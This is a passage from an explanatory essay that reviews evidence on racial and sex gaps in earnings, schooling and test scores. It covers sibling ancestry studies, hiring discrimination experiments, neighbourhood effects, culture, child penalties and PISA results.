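So the association with height mostly remained within families. An effect of −1.51 SD is a difference of about 10 cm between people with entirely European and entirely Indigenous ancestry. Wang and colleagues also counted the height-raising variants each person carried, using those known from earlier genome-wide studies. When they adjusted for this count, the effect within families fell to −0.43 SD and was no longer significant, as expected if those variants, or others correlated with them, were responsible.

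The diabetes result is statistically significant but less certain. Wang and colleagues call the estimate extremely large and imprecise, and say it is probably too high. Estimates that pass a strict significance test tend to be exaggerated, because random error that inflates an estimate also makes it more likely to pass.

For schooling, the association among unrelated people was about two SDs, but no effect was detectable within families, so the association seems to come from the environment. Wang and colleagues say the study had enough power to detect effects of 1 SD or more. The margin of error for height was about half an SD either way, and the margin for schooling was probably similar because the analysis used almost exactly the same families. That rules out an effect close to −2.03 SD, but the study could have missed an effect of a few tenths of an SD in either direction.

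The uncertainty is this large because siblings differ so little in ancestry. The standard deviation of Indigenous ancestry was 0.167 between families but only 0.020 within them. A sibling with two percentage points more Indigenous ancestry would be about 2 mm shorter on average, so the study needed many families to detect an effect that is large only when scaled to the difference between no and full Indigenous ancestry.

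The contrast with the unrelated sample is also a reason for caution about admixture regression. In that sample, African ancestry was associated with a deficit in schooling of 3.24 SD, which is hard to believe and is extrapolated from people who mostly had between 1% and 11% African ancestry. If researchers had analysed the Mexican sample only as Shibaev and Fuerst analysed their American data, ancestry would have seemed to have large effects on schooling, which comparing siblings did not confirm. Comparing siblings might not confirm the American associations either, but nobody can assume this without testing it.

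### How far the Mexican result reaches

The 15 traits did not include a test of cognitive ability, and schooling may have been a poor substitute. The main analysis divided schooling into only four levels, from little or no formal schooling to high school or university, although a version with 14 levels gave similar results. More importantly, Wang and colleagues found no sign that genes influenced schooling in these families, though their heritability estimate had a large standard error (0.11). If genes hardly affected who stayed in school, ancestry couldn't have affected schooling much through genes, even if it affected test scores that way.

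Access to schools is a plausible reason. All the participants were born in 1969 or earlier, and many Mexican children of their generations had little chance of going far in school. Mexico extended compulsory schooling from six years to nine in 1993, when even the youngest participants were past school age. De la Fuente Stevens (2026), in *Compulsory Education, Life Trajectories, and Intergenerational Mobility*, found that this reform raised the share of Indigenous people who completed lower-secondary school by 3.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 29%. Since a change in the law affected how many people finished school, years of schooling partly measure opportunity.

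The result also cannot be applied directly to Black and white Americans. African ancestry was a small part of the mixture in Mexico City, so the study provides very little evidence about it. Wang and colleagues also caution that effects in mixed families may differ from genetic differences between unmixed populations, partly because families whose parents have more varied ancestry have more weight in the estimates.

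### Would discrimination look like a genetic effect?

Comparing siblings removes differences between families, but siblings can still receive different treatment. Turkheimer, writing about an earlier version of the Mexican study, points out that Jencks's red-haired children would be treated differently from siblings without red hair, so ancestry from a population with more red hair would seem to lower attainment even among siblings. In Mexico, a sibling with more Indigenous ancestry may have darker skin and face more discrimination. Wang and colleagues accept that such discrimination could produce an effect within families.

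Turkheimer compares the problem to research he and his colleagues did on pairs of twin mothers in which only one twin had divorced. Comparing the two mothers' children removed many differences in genes and family background. But the twins had married different men, so any difference between the children might have come from their fathers. For the same reason, he thinks sibling comparisons are better at rejecting causal claims than at confirming them. A genetic explanation is seriously weakened if ancestry is associated with schooling between families but not within them, but many explanations remain if the association also holds within families. He is therefore more confident in the result for schooling than in the one for diabetes.

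The blogger wyclif, in *What we talk about when we talk about "ancestry"*, replies that discrimination of this kind is a *mediator*, not a confounder. A confounder affects both ancestry and the outcome, whereas a mediator is a step between cause and outcome. In the red-hair case, the variant leads to poor schooling through other people's behaviour. Many genetic effects on social outcomes involve such a step. For example, a variant that raised IQ would lead to more university degrees only because universities select by examination. According to wyclif, we call the first effect environmental and the second genetic because we think that schools should ignore hair colour and that universities should reward exam results. That is a judgement about what ought to change, which we can't derive from genetic data.

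wyclif is right about the terminology, but the correction doesn't rescue a genetic explanation of the kind hereditarians defend. They claim that genes affect the ability itself, and an effect that runs through skin colour would not support that claim. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know the mechanism, which is what Turkheimer asks for.

This dispute matters less for the Mexican result on schooling, because the estimate includes every route from ancestry to schooling. The near-zero estimate means that neither genes for ability nor discrimination between siblings by skin colour had a large effect on schooling, unless the two effects cancelled out. Discrimination against whole families could still have had a large effect, because comparing siblings would not detect it.

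### When siblings give the wrong answer about groups

wyclif also doubts that the effect of ancestry among people of mixed descent answers the question people care about, which is why existing ethnic groups differ. The reason is that the European ancestors of a mixed population may not have been typical Europeans.

An invented example shows how badly a sibling study could mislead. Two groups, one privileged and one not, start out genetically equal, with a quarter of each carrying a gene variant that raises some trait. Privileged carriers marry only each other. The other privileged people marry into the unprivileged group, and society counts their mixed children as unprivileged. In wyclif's simulation, after one generation, the trait-raising variant made up 44% of the privileged group's copies of the gene and only 16% of the unprivileged group's. But within the unprivileged group, every copy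 inherited from a privileged ancestor was the other variant. A sibling study of that group would find that privileged ancestry lowers the trait, although the privileged group now has the genetic advantage.

Real marriage patterns are never this strict, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. If the European men who had children with enslaved women differed genetically from other Europeans, a sibling study of African Americans would measure the effect of those men's DNA. It isn't known how typical they were. The possibility of bias is a reason for caution about both null and positive results, though bias seems unlikely to hide a large difference across thousands of variants.

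### What a larger study could settle

Other studies using this design are smaller or concern different populations. Lin, Andersen and their colleagues compared siblings of mixed Inuit and European descent in Greenland and reported effects of ancestry on waist size, hip size and insulin, but none on height. They estimated a difference in waist size of 0.42 cm for each percentage point of ancestry. That would be an implausible 42 cm from 0 to 100 percent, which suggests that the sample of 697 families was too small for reliable estimates. Researchers also found that ancestry patterns among white British people had modest effects within families on height and schooling, so this design can detect effects on schooling.

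Nobody seems to have published a large sibling study of African ancestry and test scores. The Mexican figures give a rough idea of how large one would need to be. If genes accounted for 80% of a one-SD gap, and Black Americans have on average 73% African ancestry, the effect of going from 0% to 100% African ancestry would be about 1.1 SD. A sample as large and precise as the Mexican one would probably detect that. If genes accounted for 10% of the gap, the effect would be only 0.14 SD. Detecting it would take roughly 50 times as many families, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

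So such a study could refute Rushton and Jensen's estimate, but not the claim that genes contribute something. Turkheimer complains that hereditarians often retreat to that weaker claim, which leaves their opponents trying to prove that the contribution is exactly zero. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because it could come from genes that affect ability or from discrimination by skin colour. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by measuring each sibling's skin colour with an instrument and testing whether ancestry still predicts scores among siblings with equally dark skin.

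## How much do discrimination, neighbourhood and culture explain?

Ancestry studies test for genetic causes but don't measure environmental ones. To measure those, researchers often compare members of two groups who are alike in some respect, such as their parents' income, and see how much of the gap remains. People tend to attribute the remaining gap to discrimination and the part that disappeared to income, but either conclusion can be wrong.

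### What controlling for income can hide

In this diagram, each arrow means that one thing affects another:

- discrimination against parents → parents' income → child's adult income
- inherited traits → parents' income
- inherited traits → child's adult income

Suppose only the first line operates. Discrimination costs Black parents $20,000 a year, and each extra $10,000 of parental income adds $2,000 to what a child later earns. Black children will then grow up to earn $4,000 less on average, entirely because of discrimination. But a researcher who compares children whose parents earn the same will find no gap, because the comparison holds parental income constant and discrimination acted only through parental income.

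Now suppose that parents' money has no effect on children's earnings, and that a trait passed from parent to child raises earnings in both generations. Comparing children at the same parental income will shrink the gap again, because parents with equal incomes are more alike in the trait. This time the researcher will wrongly attribute to income a difference that comes from the trait. This is a realistic worry for comparisons between individuals. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* that polygenic scores account for 12 to 16% of differences in schooling among Europeans, although about half of that reflects the clustering of resources in families and assortative mating. The trait needn't be genetic, since children also learn habits from their parents.

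If discrimination and inherited traits both affect income, comparing Black and white children whose parents earn the same amount can also hide a disadvantage the Black children face elsewhere. Black parents who earn $60,000 despite discrimination probably have more of whatever else raises earnings than white parents who earn $60,000, and their children may share that advantage. Measurement error usually has the opposite effect. Black families tend to have much less wealth than white families with the same income in a given year, so matching families on that income leaves a gap that better data would reduce.

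### Fictitious job applications

Random assignment avoids these problems. In a *correspondence experiment*, researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign names to them at random, so a consistent difference in replies must come from how employers react to the names. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than equivalent applications with distinctively Black names, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

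*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports a much larger version. They sent about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. At those rates, a Black applicant needs about 43 applications to get ten replies, compared with about 40 for a white applicant.

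The gap is about 9% of the Black contact rate, much smaller than the earlier 50%, partly because these employers replied to far more applicants. Two other recent experiments found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points, close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues estimated after adjustment. But fewer applicants in those experiments got replies, so the relative gaps were larger, at 23% and 17%. Very large employers may also discriminate less than small ones.

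The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which no more than about one should be a false alarm. Companies that recruited centrally had much smaller gaps. The average gap between men and women was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

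These results show that some employers treat applicants differently because of race, but not why. An employer may dislike Black workers or may believe that they are less productive on average, and either would produce the same gap. In the 1990s, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that the gap can also depend on the quality of the fictitious résumés. Suppose employers think that one group varies more in qualities a résumé doesn't show. If the résumés are mediocre, applicants from that group are more likely to be good enough, so they get more replies even if employers think the groups are equal on average. If the résumés are strong, applicants from that group get fewer replies.

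The experiments also don't measure discrimination in interviews, pay, promotion and dismissal, or in jobs that people get through friends. And no one can convert a contact gap directly into lost income. Applicants who know which employers discriminate most can avoid them, which would reduce the loss, but the loss would be greater if those employers paid the best wages.

### Skills and wages

If employers paid equally skilled people equally, the Black-white wage gap should disappear among workers with the same skills. Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, tested this with a national survey whose participants had taken the US military's qualification test in 1980. They used only people who were 18 or younger when they took the test. Almost none of them had started college or full-time work, so discrimination in either couldn't have affected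 their scores. They then compared Black and white participants' hourly wages from 1990 and 1991, when the participants were in their late twenties.

Black men earned about 22% less per hour than white men, but only 7% less than white men of the same age with the same test score. Black women earned about 17% less than white women, but slightly more than white women of the same age with the same score, though this small advantage was within the margin of error. Test scores therefore accounted for about 70% of the gap among men (on the logarithmic scale economists use for wages) and all of it among women. Adjusting for years of schooling instead removed only about a fifth of the gap among men.

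There is fairly good evidence that test bias doesn't explain this result. The National Academy of Sciences compared soldiers' test scores with how well they did job tasks such as first aid and land navigation. The scores slightly overpredicted Black soldiers' performance, as one would expect from an unbiased test with some random error.

The men missing from the wage data are a greater problem. About 9% of the Black men and 2.5% of the white men had no recent work, and they would probably have earned low wages. When Neal and Johnson counted them as earning less than the typical worker with similar skills, the gap in median wages was about 30% before adjusting for test scores and 13% after. They regarded 13% as an upper bound.

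Leaving out people without jobs may affect the result even more among women. In a 2004 paper, Neal pointed out that young white women without jobs were typically married to working men, while their Black counterparts were typically single mothers receiving government aid. The white women had probably left better-paid work. Neal estimated that the true gap between the wages Black and white women could earn was at least 60% larger than the recorded gap, so the finding that skills explain the whole gap is doubtful.

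Lang and Manove, in *Education and Labor Market Discrimination*, object that Black Americans get more education than white Americans with similar test scores, so they should earn more. When Lang and Manove adjusted for both, a substantial wage gap reappeared. Neal and Johnson had tried several versions of this adjustment, and the gap among men stayed between 5 and 9%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the sample and method. Roland Fryer followed the same survey into its participants' early forties, when the gap among men was larger, and reported in 2010 that it fell from 39% to 11% after adjusting for scores.

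None of this shows why the scores differed. Neal and Johnson treat them as a measure of learned skill, and found that family background accounted for about a third of the difference. Discrimination could also have lowered the scores, if Black teenagers or their parents invested less in skill because they expected employers to reward it less. Neal and Johnson found that an extra standard deviation on the test raised Black and white wages by similar amounts. But a study of Korean War draftees found that in 1964 the payoff was much lower for Black men than for white men, and that test scores explained only a quarter of the wage gap. The parents of Neal and Johnson's participants had grown up in that labour market, so they may have expected a lower payoff for their children too.

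Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003), in *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, consider this objection and reply that gaps in ability appear very early, before children can have formed such expectations. That is a good reply about the children's own expectations, but their parents' expectations could still matter.

### Early test scores

The age at which the gap appears therefore matters. In a nationally representative sample of American infants, Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that Black babies aged 8 to 12 months scored only 0.06 SD below white babies on a test of mental function. Adjusting for a few facts about the babies' families eliminated this difference. By age 2, the gap was about 0.4 SD.

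Fryer and Levitt concluded that this result doesn't fit the simplest theories of large genetic differences in intelligence. But infant tests record behaviour such as babbling and exploring objects, and scores correlate at only about 0.3 with IQ in later childhood. Even a genetic difference of one SD in later IQ might appear as only about 0.3 SD in infancy, or perhaps not at all if the genes involved act later. The result counts against a large difference in the first year, but it doesn't show what caused the gap to appear by age 2.

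In earlier research, Fryer and Levitt followed children from the start of kindergarten, when Black children were about 0.64 SD behind white children in mathematics and 0.40 SD behind in reading. Adjusting for parents' social class, birth weight, the number of children's books at home and a few other factors reduced the mathematics gap to less than 0.1 SD and put Black children slightly ahead in reading. But by the end of first grade, Black children had lost about 0.2 SD relative to white children with similar backgrounds, and they continued to fall behind until third grade. Fryer and Levitt first suspected that worse schools were the cause, but after following the children for longer, they found none of the explanations they tested convincing, including school quality.

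Jesse Rothstein and Nathan Wozny showed in 2013 that part of this later gap came from measuring income poorly. When they added an estimate of families' long-run income to Fryer and Levitt's adjustments, the unexplained gap in third grade fell below 0.15 SD, less than half its previous size. So families' circumstances predict most of the gap in the early school years, but this doesn't show that they cause it. Books at home, for example, may predict children's scores because parents read them aloud, or only because parents who read well buy more of them.

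Studies of extra income give mixed results. Gordon Dahl and Lance Lochner used changes in US tax credits to estimate that an extra $1,000 a year raised poor children's test scores by about 0.06 SD. But in Baby's First Years, an experiment that randomly gave low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month, researchers found no clear difference in the children's development at age 4. Other aspects of growing up poor may therefore matter more than family income at the time of the test. These payments were also small compared with lasting differences in family wealth and neighbourhood.

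### Sons and daughters of parents with the same income

*Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States* (Chetty, Hendren and colleagues, 2018) used linked tax and census records for nearly the whole US population to compare Black and white children whose parents had the same income. The sons differed greatly, with Black men earning lower wages and being less likely to work than white men, while the daughters hardly differed on either measure. Adjusting for parents' marital status, education and wealth explained very little of the remaining gap.

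The contrast is hard to explain by anything that should affect sons and daughters equally. If Black children's disadvantage came only from having less family wealth, for example, daughters should be disadvantaged too. Chetty and colleagues also concluded that differences in ability don't explain the pattern, partly because the Black-white gap in school test scores is about as large among girls as among boys. But Neal and Johnson found that test scores account for most of the wage gap among men. Both findings can be true if something offsets the effect of lower scores among women. For example, white women may work less because they more often have a high-earning husband, or employers may treat Black men worse than Black women.

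Women's individual earnings also don't fully measure their standard of living. *Re-Centering Family Structure in Opportunity Insights’ Work on Intergenerational Mobility* (Winship and Icaza Díaz, 2026) reviews 11 studies by Chetty's research group, Opportunity Insights. It notes that the Black-white gap in mobility is two-thirds smaller when measured by individual income than by household income, mainly because Black Americans are much less likely to be married.

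Winship and Icaza Díaz think Chetty's group has underestimated the effect of growing up with a single parent. Across 741 local areas, the share of families headed by a single mother correlated at −0.76 with the later incomes of children from poorer families, more strongly than any other factor examined. Chetty's group found that the gap between Black and white men is as large among those with married parents as among those with single parents, which seems to rule out family structure as its cause. But that comparison again holds parental income constant, so it will miss most of the harm if single parenthood harms children mainly because one parent earns less than two.

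Two-parent families with very low incomes are also unusual, because they are poor despite having two potential earners. They may have other problems, such as illness, that make marriage look less beneficial than it is. These are good reasons to think the studies understate the effect of marriage, but they don't show how large the effect is. Even children of married parents did worse in areas with many single mothers (the correlation was −0.65), so either neighbours' families matter or something else about those places harms everyone.

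### Neighbourhoods

Children who grow up in different places have different prospects, but parents choose where to live, so the differences may partly reflect parental traits that would help their children anywhere. The best evidence comes from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that began in the 1990s. The US government used a lottery to offer housing vouchers to some of about 4,600 poor families in high-poverty areas. Children who moved before age 13 went to neighbourhoods with poverty rates about 22 percentage points lower, and they earned 31% more as young adults than they otherwise would have. Children who moved later showed no gain. *Neighborhoods Matter* (Chyn and Katz, 2021) reviews this and other research and concludes that childhood neighbourhoods affect earnings and education in the long run, while the effects on adults' own work are unclear.

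Researchers disagree more about how far neighbourhoods explain differences across the whole country. Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren compared children who made similar moves at different ages. For each year children spent in the new place, their outcomes moved about 4% closer to those of children already living there. A child who moves at age 4 rather than 8 would therefore close about an extra 16% of the difference between the two places. *The Opportunity Atlas* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that neighbourhoods themselves cause 60% of the variation in outcomes between them.

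This method assumes that parents who move early don't differ from those who move late in ways that affect their children. *Is Zip Code Destiny?* (Eshaghnia, 2022) finds evidence in detailed Danish records that they do. Eshaghnia also ran the analysis on babies' length at birth, which a later move can't affect. Yet children whose parents moved to places with longer newborns had been longer at birth, and the relationship was about 4% stronger for each year earlier the family moved, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moving on Up* (2025). This suggests that the method picks up differences between parents, although Chetty and colleagues found no similar pattern in California, according to the same post.

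In a 2025 article excerpted by the Archbridge Institute, Heckman and Eshaghnia attributed the differences between places to parents sorting themselves into neighbourhoods. That overstates the role of sorting. They point out that Moving to Opportunity didn't improve adults' employment or young people's education, but they leave out that the youngest children later earned more. Sorting can't explain that result, because a lottery decided which families received the offer to move. Opportunity Insights replied that neighbourhoods matter alongside families. The evidence that neighbourhoods have some effect is much stronger than the evidence for the 60% figure.

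Neighbourhoods could have a large effect on earnings without explaining the racial gap. Chetty and colleagues found that Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys with the same parental income in 99% of census tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people. Boys of both races did better in low-poverty tracts, but the gap was larger there. It was relatively small in a few low-poverty tracts where white residents showed little racial bias and many Black fathers were present, but fewer than 5% of Black children grow up in such places. Neighbourhoods seem to contribute to the overall gap because Black children more often live in poor ones, but moving everyone to equally prosperous areas would probably leave much of the gap among men.

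*Changing Opportunity* shows that local conditions can change the gap quickly. Among people born into the poorest fifth of families in 1978, Black Americans were 14.7 percentage points more likely than white Americans to stay there, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports. For those born in 1992, the difference was 4.1 points. Chetty and colleagues linked such changes to employment among the parents in a child's community, defined by race, class and county. Children did better where employment among those parents had risen, and the effect was larger for children who moved there at younger ages. Children were also affected more by employment among the parents of children born in the same year as them, so the children probably influenced each other.

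Parental employment may be a proxy for other changes in those communities, and early and late movers may differ here too. But fourteen years is far too short for genes to have caused the change.

### How to test for the effects of culture

People can easily explain a group's success by saying that its culture values success, with no evidence except the success itself. A cultural explanation is testable only if culture means beliefs and habits that people learn from others and keep, at least for a while, after their circumstances change. A cultural difference should then persist among people who have moved elsewhere, and researchers should be able to measure the belief separately from the outcome.

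Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli tested the influence of culture in 2009 by studying American-born women whose parents had immigrated. The women faced the same laws and broadly the same economy, but their parents came from countries where women's lives differed. Fernández and Fogli used the 1970 census to see whether the share of women who worked in the parents' country in 1950 predicted how much the daughters worked. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the daughters worked about 7.5% more hours a week on average. When the country's birth rate was one standard deviation higher, they had about 0.4 more children on average.

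Daughters inherit genes as well as beliefs, so this design can't exclude a genetic explanation by itself. But Fernández and Fogli found stronger effects among groups that tended to live close together, which makes more sense if people learn from their neighbours. Women's employment has also changed greatly within a generation in many countries, far faster than genes could. Cultural transmission is easy to mistake for genetic inheritance. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, mathematical models from the 1970s showed that habits passed from parents to children can make a trait look highly heritable.

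Amy Hsin and Yu Xie found in 2014 that Asian American children's lead over white children in school came mainly from greater effort, as rated by their teachers, rather than from higher cognitive test scores or richer families. They traced part of the difference in effort to a stronger belief that achievement depends on effort. This is better evidence than an appeal to "Asian values", because they measured a belief and a behaviour separately from achievement. However, teachers may rate children as hard-working because they get good grades, or because they are Asian.

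### Groups that prospered despite hostility

The economist Thomas Sowell has long argued that discrimination explains less than people think, because some groups prospered despite severe hostility. In *Ethnic America* (1981), he reported that Japanese American families had incomes 32% above the national average, less than thirty years after the government had interned most Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Black Americans of Caribbean descent had incomes 6% below the average, compared with 38% below for Black Americans as a whole. Employers could rarely tell the two groups apart by appearance, so Sowell concluded that colour prejudice alone couldn't explain the larger gap, and he attributed much of it to culture and history.

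The Caribbean comparison shows that colour prejudice isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate culture from selective migration. Cynthia Feliciano compared immigrants from 32 places with the people who had stayed behind, and found that the immigrants were more educated in every case but Puerto Rico. In 1994, Kristin Butcher found that Black immigrants had similar employment and wages to Black Americans who had left the state where they were born, which suggests that much of the immigrants' advantage reflects the kind of people who move.

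Selective migration is a weaker objection to some of Sowell's other examples. Many early Japanese immigrants were farm labourers, but their children did well. Selection can also work through culture, if ambitious parents pass on their habits.

A group's success despite discrimination also doesn't show that discrimination had no effect. Nathaniel Hilger found that Asian Americans' incomes in California rose rapidly after the Second World War mostly because they earned more at the same level of education, rather than because of unusual gains in education. They seem to have had skills that employers weren't paying for, and to have been paid more for them when prejudice declined. Discrimination also took different forms for different groups. Slavery and segregated schools kept many Black Americans from acquiring skills and property over several generations, and equal treatment by employers would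 not immediately undo that.

### Why nobody can divide up the gaps

Discrimination affects who hears back from employers, childhood neighbourhoods affect poor children's later earnings, and there is good evidence that culture affects women's work and family size. It is much harder to say what share of a racial gap each explains. In Neal and Johnson's data, about 70% of the racial wage gap among men was associated with differences in test scores measured before they started work. The wage data can't show why the scores differed. If discrimination had nothing to do with the scores, it would account for at most about 30% of the gap, or somewhat more if men without jobs are included. If the scores differed entirely because of how schools, lenders and employers had treated these men's families, discrimination would account for nearly all of the gap.

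Dividing a gap among its causes is even harder when the causes depend on each other. Suppose a job requires both a diploma and a fair employer, and a group of applicants has neither. Providing only one would change nothing, while providing both would close the gap, so no percentage of the gap belongs to either one alone. Similarly, a good preschool may raise test scores only if later schools build on it. It is more useful to estimate the effect of changing one thing, such as the gain in earnings when a family with young children leaves a very poor neighbourhood. But Chetty, Hendren and Katz, in *Response to “The Moving to Opportunity Experiment”*, agree that the gain from moving doesn't show that reducing poverty in the old neighbourhood would help the children who stay there.

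## Are differences between men and women a separate case?

The siblings in Mexico City differed only slightly in ancestry. Brothers and sisters differ completely in sex, and chance decides which a child will be, because it depends on whether the father's sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome. On average, therefore, boys and girls have the same ancestry, parental income and neighbourhood. Segregation and selective migration can confound a comparison of racial groups, but they can't explain why brothers differ from their sisters. (The comparison is weaker in countries where many parents abort female fetuses.)

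A known biological mechanism also separates men from women, and no comparable genetic switch separates racial groups. A gene on the Y chromosome causes an embryo to develop testes, which from about the eighth week of pregnancy produce testosterone and other *androgens*, the hormones that shape the male body.

But random assignment doesn't isolate biology, because parents and teachers know a child's sex and may treat boys and girls differently from birth. A gap between brothers and sisters includes the effects of that treatment, just as a gap between Jencks's red-haired children and their siblings would. To separate the two causes, researchers need cases in which biology and upbringing don't vary together as they usually do, such as mothers who adopt, or girls whose bodies produced unusual amounts of androgens before birth.

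### Pay after a first child

American women who worked full time all year earned about 81% as much as men in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. Much of the research on the causes of this gap concerns the *child penalty*, the fall in women's earnings or employment after a first child, relative to men's. In an event study, economists follow parents from several years before the child arrives to several years after, and compare their earnings with what people their age would have earned that year without a child. Long-run estimates of the earnings penalty range from 20–25% in Scandinavia to 60% in Germany, with the United States at 30%.

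Kleven, Landais and Søgaard (2020), in *Does Biology Drive Child Penalties?*, tested whether pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding cause the child penalty. They compared about 4,600 Danish couples who had adopted their first child from abroad with 527,000 couples who had biological children. The adoptive mothers were older, better educated and better paid, so the researchers gave more weight to biological families that resembled the adoptive ones. Over the first few years, the penalty was 19.0% for biological mothers and 15.3% for adoptive mothers. Six to ten years after the child arrived, it was 17.0% for biological mothers and 18.1% for adoptive mothers. Given the margin of error, giving birth could add up to about three percentage points to the long-run penalty, but it could not explain most of the penalty.

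The weighting affects this result, since without it the long-run penalty was 3.4 points larger in biological families. Andresen and Nix (2022), in *What Causes the Child Penalty?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing adoptive, same-sex and other couples. They largely ruled out giving birth and fathers' advantage in the labour market as causes, leaving preferences, gender norms and discrimination as the main explanations.

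Biology could still contribute to the penalty through parents' preferences. In *Is the Child Penalty for Moms in the Workforce a Result of...*, the Institute for Family Studies replied to the Danish study that one sex may on average be better at parenting or enjoy it more. Adoptive mothers would share any such tendency, so comparing them with biological mothers can't detect it. The Danish data do count against the idea that couples simply protect the larger salary. In the quarter of biological families where the woman had the most earning power relative to her partner, the penalty was 16.7%, compared with 16.0% in the quarter where she had the least.

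The penalty also varies widely between countries. Kleven, Landais and Leite-Mariante (2024), in *The Child Penalty Atlas*, estimated it for employment in 134 countries. It averaged 38% in Latin America and 9% in Africa, and ranged from zero in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to 64% in Jordan. In the United States it was around 5 percentage points in the late nineteenth century, rose to almost 50 in the first half of the twentieth, and later fell to about 20. Women's biology did not change over that period, but work moved away from home, and child care is easier to combine with subsistence farming than with a salaried job in a city. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on how a society organises work. An inborn difference in how much men and women want to care for children could still contribute, because it might have had little effect on employment until work moved away from home.

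Economists also dispute how long the penalty lasts. Lundborg, Plug and Rasmussen (2024), in *Is There Really a Child Penalty in the Long Run?*, followed 18,547 childless Danish women from their first fertility treatment. Women whose treatment succeeded had earned about the same beforehand as women whose treatment failed. The first group's earnings then fell sharply, but caught up with the second group's within ten years and were slightly higher after fifteen. An event study of the same women still produced a large and lasting penalty, so the unusual sample doesn't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that women have their first child when their earnings are about to level off anyway, and event studies wrongly count this as an effect of the child.

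Leventer (2026), in *Identification of Child Penalties*, argues that the usual method errs in the opposite direction for younger parents. People who delay having children tend to have faster-growing earnings, so they are a poor guide to what early parents would have earned. Using Israeli records, Leventer estimates that for parents who had a first child at 26, the true penalty five years later was 24 to 51% larger than the usual estimate. But this correction assumes that the comparison is wrong by the same percentage for men and women. That assumption fails if only women time births to when their earnings level off.

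The penalty is therefore well established only in the short run. Children also can't explain the whole gap in pay. The women in the Danish fertility study already earned about 20% less than their partners before treatment. In Israel, parenthood accounted for 84% of the earnings gap at the birth of a first child for parents aged 26, but 59% for those aged 30. However, women whose treatment succeeded and women whose treatment failed had all hoped for a child, so comparing them misses anything they did earlier because they expected to have children, such as choosing a job with predictable hours.

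### Mathematics, reading and male variability

The 2025 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The table shows the gaps between boys and girls, averaged across OECD countries, from *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Positive numbers mean boys scored higher. The last two columns compare boys and girls at the 10th and 90th percentiles of their own sex.

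| Subject | Average | At the 10th percentile | At the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −30 | −40 | −19 |
| Science | −1 | −12 | +10 |
| Mathematics | +13 | +3 | +24 |

Girls lead by about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) in reading and boys by about 0.14 SD in mathematics, assuming an SD of about 90 to 100 points. In all three subjects, the gap between strong and weak pupils is 21 or 22 points wider among boys than among girls, which implies that the boys' SD is about 9% larger.

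The *greater male variability hypothesis* predicts this pattern, which has a large effect among the highest scorers. Suppose scores follow bell curves, boys lead by 0.14 SD on average and their spread is 9% wider. There would then be about 3.2 boys for every girl above a cut-off three SDs over the girls' average, compared with about 1.6 if the spreads were equal. The same assumptions fit the actual results at a lower cut-off, where 10% of boys and 6% of girls reached the top two levels in mathematics.

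One proposed biological cause of the wider spread in boys' test scores is that males have a single X chromosome, so the effects of an unusual variant on it are not averaged with those of a second copy. The wider spread has also been found in many places and for a long time. It appeared when Scotland tested nearly all its 11-year-olds in 1932, although boys and girls had the same average IQ. But among American 12- and 13-year-olds who scored at least 700 on the SAT mathematics test, the number of boys per girl fell from about 13 in the early 1980s to about 4 by the 1990s, which a fixed difference in variability can't explain.

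Average differences also change over time. Between 2022 and 2025 the girls' lead in reading grew by five points and the boys' lead in mathematics by four. Girls outscored boys in reading almost everywhere, by 45 points or more in Finland, Bulgaria and several other places. But there was no significant gap in Kenya or Zambia, and boys led by six points in Rwanda. The reading gap may also depend on the kind of test and the age of those taking it. An older OECD brief, *What lies behind gender inequality in education?*, reports that the gap was narrower for digital reading, and that a survey found no significant difference in digital literacy among people aged 16 to 29. The brief also reports that parents more often expect sons than daughters to work in science and engineering. These expectations are a plausible social cause, though parents may partly be responding to interests their children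 already have.

### Violent crime

The gap in violence is much larger and more consistent. Men account for about 90% of homicide suspects worldwide, according to the United Nations. In the United States from 1980 to 2008, the homicide offending rate was 15.1 per 100,000 for men and boys and 1.7 for women and girls, a ratio of almost nine to one. Even at the male rate, fewer than one in 6,000 males committed a homicide in a given year, so knowing that a particular person is male helps very little in predicting whether he will commit one.

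Manuel Eisner's historical work shows that Europe's homicide rate fell to a small fraction of its late medieval level, while men remained the great majority of killers. The gap between men and women therefore seems to have different causes from the overall level. Social conditions can matter more than sex. Japan's recent homicide rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per 100,000 is so low that Japanese men killed less often than American women did in those years.

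Testosterone is an obvious possible cause of the sex difference in aggression, but the direct evidence is weak. In 2020 Shawn Geniole and colleagues pooled the available studies and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between people's testosterone levels and aggression. Experiments in which researchers gave people testosterone showed no clear effect. But these studies mostly compare men with other men, and men's levels differ far less from each other's than from women's. Laboratory measures of aggression, such as blasting an opponent with noise, are also very different from homicide.

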